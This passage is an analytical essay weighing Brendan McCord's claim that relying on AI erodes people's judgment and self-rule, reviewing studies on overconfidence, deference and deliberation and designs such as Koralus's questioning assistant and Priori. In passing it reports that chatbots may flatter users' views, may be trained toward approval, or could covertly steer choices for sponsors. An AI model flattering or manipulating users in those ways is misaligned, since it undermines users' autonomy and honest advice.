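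McCord concludes that "the people most embedded in AI-assisted work were most wrong" about what AI was doing to their independent capacity. The study doesn't support this. Fernandes and colleagues asked people how well they understood AI, not how much they used it, and didn't test whether using it had changed their independent capacity. Technical understanding had a correlation of only about 0.2 with overestimation, so it accounts for roughly 4% of the variation. Self-rated skill at *using* AI was not significantly correlated with overestimation. Such self-ratings may not measure skill well anyway. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' ratings of their own AI literacy did not predict how well they managed an AI's help in a science task.

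Fernandes and colleagues ran a second experiment with 452 people, including a control group that didn't use ChatGPT, and offered participants extra money for estimating their scores accurately. People who used ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 questions, and the control group did so by 3.9. So overconfidence was common, but AI doesn't seem to have caused it.

One detail of the first experiment bears more directly on McCord's claim. Before the test, participants guessed on average that they would get 11.64 questions right without AI. Afterward, their average guess was 11.61. Forty minutes with ChatGPT had barely changed their estimate of what they could do alone. If someone's ability declined over ten years while her estimate of it stayed just as steady, she wouldn't notice the decline.

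Other evidence is mixed. In the Turkish trial, students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. But the 704 participants in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) on average underestimated their scores on a final test. Those who had practiced without AI were about 0.9 points too low out of six, and those who had used a plain AI assistant were about 0.5 points too low, a difference that could be due to chance.

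### Whether people defer more

METR accidentally found a sign of growing reliance on AI when it tried to repeat its trial with newer tools. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

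METR didn't find that these developers had forgotten how to program, though. It thinks they were reluctant to work without AI mainly because they expected it to save them more time than before. The pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Their reluctance is evidence that people become attached to AI as it improves, which McCord's loop requires, but a useful tool would have that effect even if nobody's ability declined.

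McCord cares most about decisions that have little to do with code. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, and for ones in which users handed Claude moral judgments or decisions that ought to express their own values. Sharma and McCain were working at Anthropic at the time.

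In severe cases, a user might tell Claude that she trusts only its ethical guidance, or let Claude make many decisions across different parts of her life, which is close to what the fictional Claude Boys did. Each kind of case appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Even at these low rates, a chatbot that has a hundred million conversations a day would have at least 10,000 of each kind every day.

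Less extreme cases were much more common in conversations about personal life. About 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software. Like Bi's friend, some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and seem to have sent the AI's words almost unchanged. A few later regretted messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

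Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. McCord would be right to stress this, because it suggests that people may welcome the kind of help he thinks undermines self-rule, and a company that trains its AI on their approval may end up supplying more of it. Risky conversations also became more common in this feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed.

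But nobody followed the same users over time. A man who asks Claude to write all his messages may have previously asked his sister, and may stop asking anyone once he is married. Sharma and colleagues also found no confirmed case of a user adopting a value judgment that conflicted with their own values, although a user could easily do so without telling Claude. They say their definition of disempowerment concerns outcomes, not capacities, so their figures can't show whether anyone's judgment had weakened.

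### From exam scores to self-rule

The table shows which of McCord's factual claims each study tested, and for how long.

| Study | Effect of AI on unaided ability | Whether people misjudge themselves or AI's effect | Whether the same people defer more over time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Tested in math | Tested for learning | Not tested | Four 90-minute sessions |
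| Becker and colleagues | Not tested | Tested for time saved | Not tested | About five months |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Not tested | Tested for test scores | Not tested | One sitting |
| Google | Tested in math | Not tested | Not tested | Eight weeks |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Tested in math | Not tested | Not tested, but use was low in year two | Two school years |
| Sharma and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | One week, plus a year of user feedback |

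The studies that tested unaided ability tested school math. An algebra problem has an answer that a teacher can mark, unlike a woman's decision that she would rather have an interesting job than a large house. A student who fails algebra may know very well what she wants from life, and a brilliant mathematician could let a chatbot choose his career. McCord relies on Mill's comparison of judgment to a muscle to get from exam scores to self-rule. But exercise mostly strengthens the muscles that people use, so it's unclear whether skipping math practice weakens the capacity to set priorities.

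Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need that skill to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on it. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars, but has a GPS, hasn't lost any power to live by her own values. McCord could accept this and reply that judging what matters is the skill he is worried about. He would then need evidence about that skill, and the studies he cites don't provide it.

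Most of these studies were short, so they could understate harm or overstate it. If judgment weakens over ten years, four classroom sessions would show almost none of the decline. But students who rely on ChatGPT in their first week might learn to use it better after a bad exam, and a short study could miss that improvement.

McCord's claim is also hard to disprove, because he expects people who defer to AI to get good results and feel well served. Evidence that users are content or make better decisions therefore wouldn't count against him. Testing his claim requires taking the AI away, as Bastani and colleagues did, but from people who have used it for years to make decisions about how to live.

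Researchers could test McCord's claim that judgment withers when people rely on AI by giving a choice engine to a random half of a large group for five years, to use for insurance, medical treatment and career moves. Everyone would then make new choices without help. The researchers could check how well people explained their priorities and whether they stuck to them under pressure. They could also give everyone a new adviser that secretly favored its sponsors, and see who noticed. If the engine's users did as well as everyone else on all these tests, McCord's claim would be wrong, at least for that engine over that period. If they also delegated no more in the fifth year than in the first, there would be no loop of growing reliance. If they did worse only in the areas they had delegated, he would be partly right, and people could still protect their judgment about work and friendship by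 continuing to make those decisions themselves.

A trial like this could test McCord's prediction that AI will leave people unable to govern themselves, though no result would refute his separate claim that choosing has value in itself. METR's experience suggests that the trial will become harder to run as AI improves. The people who rely on AI most, who are also the people McCord worries about most, may refuse to join a group that has to do without it.

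## What would AI that protects autonomy look like?

McCord doesn't think developers should wait for such a trial. He wants them to build AI that improves people's ability to choose without choosing for them, even if people then make more mistakes. In the Oxford podcast interview *From Philosophy to Code* (McCord and Green, 2025), he said that society can soften the consequences of bad decisions, but nobody could prevent them all without "an unacceptable level of paternalism".

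McCord would trust very capable AI systems only if people can question, revise and refuse their guidance. But he still objects to Sunstein's mild Choice Engine, which lets everyone refuse its advice. A pilot who hasn't flown by hand for ten years can switch off the autopilot at any time, but she may no longer have the skill to fly safely without it. To meet McCord's condition, a builder therefore has to preserve users' judgment as well as let them refuse the system's guidance.

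### What McCord proposes to build

McCord's early proposals are mostly goals. In *AI: Standing at the Crossroads*, a paper for the Alliance for Responsible Citizenship, he asks for AI that strengthens human reason, resists central control and gives people access to competing viewpoints. In a 2025 article for The Spectator Australia, *How can we develop AI that helps, rather than harms, people?*, he calls for research, "decentralised prototypes" and legal frameworks for a more decentralized liberalism. An engineer couldn't start work from either description, and McCord doesn't say what the legal frameworks would require.

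He was more specific in *Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?* (2025), a Reason essay he wrote with the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus and Greg Lukianoff, who heads the free-speech group FIRE. They suggest an AI challenger that attacks a user's assumptions, an arena where models debate before a live audience, and a tamper-proof public log of every answer a model gives, all of which engineers could build. Cosmos has since funded projects similar to two of them: Interlocutor, which makes the strongest case for opposing views, and the Anti Lethe Machine, a ledger that tracks how AI answers change over time.

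The log could help reveal whether a new owner had secretly altered a trusted AI adviser to favor sponsors, since outsiders could compare its old and new answers. But people ask AI about their marriages and illnesses, and few would want the replies on a public ledger. A company could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each answer, which would show whether anyone had altered the record later, but outsiders couldn't read the answers to check for favoritism. A log of replies to standard test questions would avoid the privacy problem, although it could miss bias that appears only in personal advice.

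The Reason essay also proposes that users should be free to move their data between AI systems. Engineers could build this too, but companies that profit when customers find it hard to leave would have to cooperate.

### Koralus's assistant that asks questions

The most developed design comes from Koralus (2025), and McCord called it one of the most exciting developments in the field. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* starts from a dilemma. Life keeps getting more complicated, so people who refuse AI help may become ineffective and lose agency, especially if they compete with people who accept it. But people who let AI frame their choices may find that their priorities are no longer their own, and so lose autonomy. Koralus uses "autonomy" somewhat more broadly than McCord does, to mean ownership of one's judgments, including judgments about facts.

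Koralus rejects Sunstein's argument that nudging is unavoidable because someone always has to arrange the options. Nudging might seem to solve the dilemma, since it helps people choose well and leaves every option open. But Koralus replies that people in old cities laid out streets over centuries without a plan, so it would be odd to call urban planning inevitable. An arrangement nobody designed differs from one an official designed to produce a particular choice. Koralus also points out that wording makes little difference to many choices.

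Koralus's deeper objection is that defaults can keep people from learning. In the mid-twentieth century, many employees received a pension without having to plan for it, so accepting whatever the employer offered was sensible. Then the pension system changed, and the same habit left people with too little. Automatic enrollment in a retirement fund fixes the current problem but gives people no practice in planning, so the next change may leave them unprepared again. Koralus therefore thinks a policy maker should ask how a default affects people's ability to adapt, as well as whether it is the right default now.

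Personalized AI nudges also make it harder for citizens to hold designers accountable. People can argue in public about a warning on a sugary drink because everyone sees the same one, but when an AI steers each person differently, nobody knows what the others saw. This is a good objection to Choice Engines, but users of Koralus's own assistant couldn't easily compare experiences either, because it would be highly personalized too. He relies on each user's control over her own system as the safeguard.

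Koralus models his assistant on a philosophy tutor. A good tutor makes sure that her students have considered the main questions, but she doesn't try to convert them to her own view, and they may end up disagreeing with her. Suppose a student believes that knowledge is justified true belief. The tutor asks about a man who looks at a stopped watch that shows noon, and it happens to be noon. The man has a justified true belief about the time, but most people say he doesn't *know* it. Koralus says that if the student changes her mind, the new view is hers, even though the tutor supplied the question.

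He calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A judgment is in equilibrium if the person would keep it no matter which relevant questions they considered. In his example, a man would normally order fish and vegetables, and would still order them after thinking about it. But he is in a hurry, and when a delivery app shows him a list of the most popular dishes, he picks one for fear of missing out. All his options were still available, but he made a choice he wouldn't keep if he thought about it.

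The assistant would draw on what Koralus calls an "inquiry complex", a structured set of questions that a community has learned to ask about a subject. A user might adopt one set from doctors and another from her church. The assistant would raise the questions that matter for her decision while requiring as little effort from her as possible. She would own the system and control its configuration, and her deliberations would stay private. Assistants and sets of questions would compete in a marketplace.

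This could work well for medicine or personal finance, where experienced people largely agree on what to ask. It is less clear who knows the right questions to ask about whether to have children. Koralus concedes that nobody can fully settle which questions are appropriate, since that is itself open to inquiry.

Questions can also steer people. An article from Bocconi University describes an assistant that responds to a request for a restaurant by asking whether the user wants meat or fish, how formal the place should be, and what her budget is. By the end, the user feels that the assistant has chosen for her. Koralus says manipulators can ask questions too, so the assistant must aim at the truth. But a user can't inspect its aims. A builder could test for steering by giving similar users the same questions in different orders. If the order changed their decisions, the assistant wouldn't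 have brought them to equilibrium.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a trial of whether AI advice, including advice that encourages reflection, reduces bias in people's choices. In the trial, 3,793 British and American adults faced four scenarios designed to trigger known biases, such as throwing good money after bad. Some had no AI, some could click for AI advice, some saw advice automatically and some saw advice that encouraged reflection. AI could reduce bias, but the effect depended on the AI's design and the type of bias. Builders therefore have reason to test Koralus's method separately for each kind of decision. The trial doesn't settle the separate question of whether the method protects autonomy, because a person can reflect carefully and still choose badly.

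### Priori and DeliberationBench

Two projects funded by Cosmos show how builders might put parts of this program into practice. Priori, described on the Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants* page, reveals unstated choices that an AI system made while writing an answer, such as what to emphasize and which values to assume. It displays them beside the answer as controls the user can adjust. In McCord's example of the car buyer, Priori might show how much weight the system gave to safety and let her change it.

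This addresses constitutional drift, because a person can't object to a priority she doesn't know the system has assumed. But an answer contains many hidden choices, and Priori has to select which ones to show. Users may also ignore the controls, as most people ignore cookie banners. Priori's developer, Steven Molotnikov, and another grantee, Cathy Fang, are studying its effects on autonomy but have not published results.

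*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) has tested whether AI changes people's political opinions in the way that discussion with other people does. Its standard comes from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss proposals in small groups. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading AI models. About a quarter, chosen at random, talked about travel as a control. The others discussed policies that citizens had already debated in four such polls, 65 proposals in all.

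About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues found no such association in the control group, so discussing policy probably caused it. The six models had similar effects.

The AI conversations didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer, however. In the earlier polls on US policy, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the AI conversations, it was 0.03 points wider, which is indistinguishable from no change. The researchers aren't sure why, but they suggest in a post for Cosmos, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, that the models may have flattered people's existing views.

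A more basic limitation for McCord's purposes is that the benchmark measures where people's opinions end up, not how they got there. A model could score very well by telling everyone what earlier citizens had concluded and persuading them to defer to those conclusions. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model might move people in the right direction with faulty arguments, and they don't want companies to train models to maximize the score. A bad score would therefore be a useful warning, but the benchmark can't show whether users exercised their own judgment.

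### An illustration: which job should she take?

Suppose a nurse has offers from a hospital and a clinic. The hospital pays more, but the clinic would leave her more free time. She rates both jobs out of ten and asks an AI which to take.

| | Pay | Free time |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 9 | 4 |
| Clinic | 6 | 8 |

An assistant built to recommend looks through her past conversations, finds months of questions about budgeting, and infers that pay should count for 70% of the decision. The hospital scores 7.5 and the clinic 6.6, so it tells her to take the hospital job and gives a fluent explanation. She can refuse, but she'll find little in the explanation to argue with. In a thesis on AI decision support, Zhang argues that people often can't work well with finished recommendations like this, particularly wrong ones, because they had no part in producing them. Adding explanations to the recommendations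 has had mixed results.

An assistant built on McCord's and Koralus's principles would show her the 70% and let her change it, as Priori might. It would point out that the clinic scores higher if pay counts for less than about 57%, then ask what she wants the extra money for. She realizes she was budgeting for a loan she paid off last month, and decides pay should count for 40%. The clinic now scores 7.2 and the hospital 6.0.

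The assistant can do that arithmetic for her, and even say "on those priorities, the clinic", without making the choice for her. McCord's distinction between a tool and a substitute for judgment depends on who set the 40%, so the assistant doesn't have to withhold an answer. She might still choose the hospital because it is near the sea, which neither score includes, and McCord would accept the risk that she regrets it a year later.

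A better recommending assistant might have discovered the cleared loan and suggested the clinic at once. Both assistants would then have led her to the same job, one in a minute and the other in perhaps half an hour. The extra time was wasted if only the job matters, but if McCord is right, she used it to find out what she wants.

### How McCord expects change to come

McCord puts his hopes in what he calls philosopher-builders, technologists who ask what purpose their technology should serve as well as how to build it. In the Oxford interview, he complained that most technologists take that purpose from the market or a small circle in Silicon Valley. About half the students in the Oxford seminar he helps teach come from computer science and half from philosophy. They might read Mill on how societies correct their errors, then hear from someone who works on collective intelligence at an AI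 company.

Cosmos also funds people to build working prototypes, usually with grants of up to $10,000 and a 90-day deadline. Its largest group so far has 80 grantees. Some of their projects closely follow the ideas above, including a medical AI that asks about a patient's values before it recommends treatment and a chatbot called PAUSE that resists giving final verdicts on difficult questions. For longer research, Cosmos helped create the Human-Centered AI Lab at Oxford, which Koralus directs.

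McCord has little faith in regulation. In the Spectator article he criticized the European Union's AI Act for "complex compliance requirements" and warned that a few companies could capture the regulators and use the rules to entrench themselves. He prefers competition because users who can compare AI systems will catch more mistakes.

His distrust of regulation makes sense for his central worry, since no regulator could sensibly forbid good advice on the grounds that people might take it too often. But the same EU law also restricts harmful manipulation by AI, as Hewitt and colleagues note, and he fears something close to this, an adviser that exploits the trust it has earned. His proposal to let users take their data elsewhere would probably also need legal force, because the companies that hold the most data have the least reason to release it.

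### Would people choose it?

Competition serves McCord's aim only if customers want AI that protects their autonomy. Koralus asks who would buy an AI agent that shows them gruesome health warnings they dislike. Customers might also reject an agent that answers a simple request with a series of questions. Users in the Anthropic study by Sharma and colleagues gave riskier conversations higher approval than average, which suggests that customers will often choose convenience over autonomy.

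People do sometimes pay for effort, as they do at gyms. Cosmos reports that Wondering, a learning app by one of its grantees, reached number two on Product Hunt, where users vote for new products. But people who download a learning app already want to learn, so its popularity doesn't show that people would welcome effort in tasks they usually want to finish, such as choosing health insurance at midnight.

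The harder problem is that buyers can't see the quality McCord wants companies to compete on. A customer quickly notices a slow or inaccurate assistant, but if her judgment weakens over ten years, she may never connect the loss with the product. Better measurement could help, and Cosmos is funding some, including an assessment of whether people direct AI or defer to it. Large employers or schools might use such results when choosing a system. McCord said that nobody could justify research on how machines might help people cultivate virtue "in terms of the business model". If so, much of this work needs philanthropy or public money, and prototypes at $10,000 each are a small start.

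One can also object on principle that an assistant overrides its users' decisions about how to decide when it withholds answers they ask for. Koralus's view that reason doesn't require people to consider every question offers a partial reply. Someone enjoying dinner with friends has no duty to wonder whether there is a better dinner elsewhere. People also arrange their lives so that quick answers serve them well. Someone who stocks her fridge carefully, for example, can eat whatever she finds in it. On this view, an assistant should often answer directly, and raise a question only when the answer to it might well change the user's decision. That would remove most of the annoyance, but the assistant would still have to judge which decisions deserve more thought.

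A better solution is to let the user decide in advance. One Cosmos grantee is building Hold Me To It, which lets students write their own limits on how they use AI. A student who tells it not to write her essays sets the standard herself, like the user who asks an engine to stop her snacking. This won't reach people who don't want to limit themselves, and they may be the people McCord worries about most. If he respects their self-rule, he has to persuade them to set limits rather than have designers impose limits on them.

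### Uptake in 2026

On May 20, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the annual Cosmos lecture in Oxford to more than 400 people and then talked with McCord on stage. In the abstract for *Change is inevitable. Autonomy is not* (Clark, 2026), he called choosing how to maintain and enhance mental autonomy "the greatest challenge in front of us." McCord's concern has therefore reached the leadership of a major AI company, but Clark was already an insider, since the Cosmos Institute had named him one of its founding fellows in 2024.

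In June, the Cosmos Institute announced new senior research fellows. According to its *Introducing the Cosmos Research Group*, they will help build "the philosophical foundations for AI" as AI makes persuasion, inquiry and delegation much easier. This extends McCord's question from individuals to the institutions of a free society. Koralus had been a senior fellow since 2025 and holds an Oxford professorship that bears McCord's name. The program's growth shows that McCord can attract scholars and money, but independent researchers have yet to test most of its designs.

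AI companies have also written rules about dependence for their own models. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to optimize for engagement or reliance. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone wants a piece of code but doesn't want to learn to write it. In its Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to steer users toward the models' own agenda and discourages behavior that could make people emotionally reliant on them. Both companies had other reasons to adopt such rules, including complaints about flattering chatbots, so the rules aren't evidence of McCord's influence.

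Anthropic's standard would answer much of the objection about imposed effort, because it lets people delegate what they don't care to learn. But Claude often has to guess what a user would endorse on reflection, and McCord criticized Choice Engines for making the same kind of guess. Companies could reduce the guessing by asking users which decisions they want to think through themselves. Many users would probably never change the setting, though, so the company's default would apply to them and act as a nudge.
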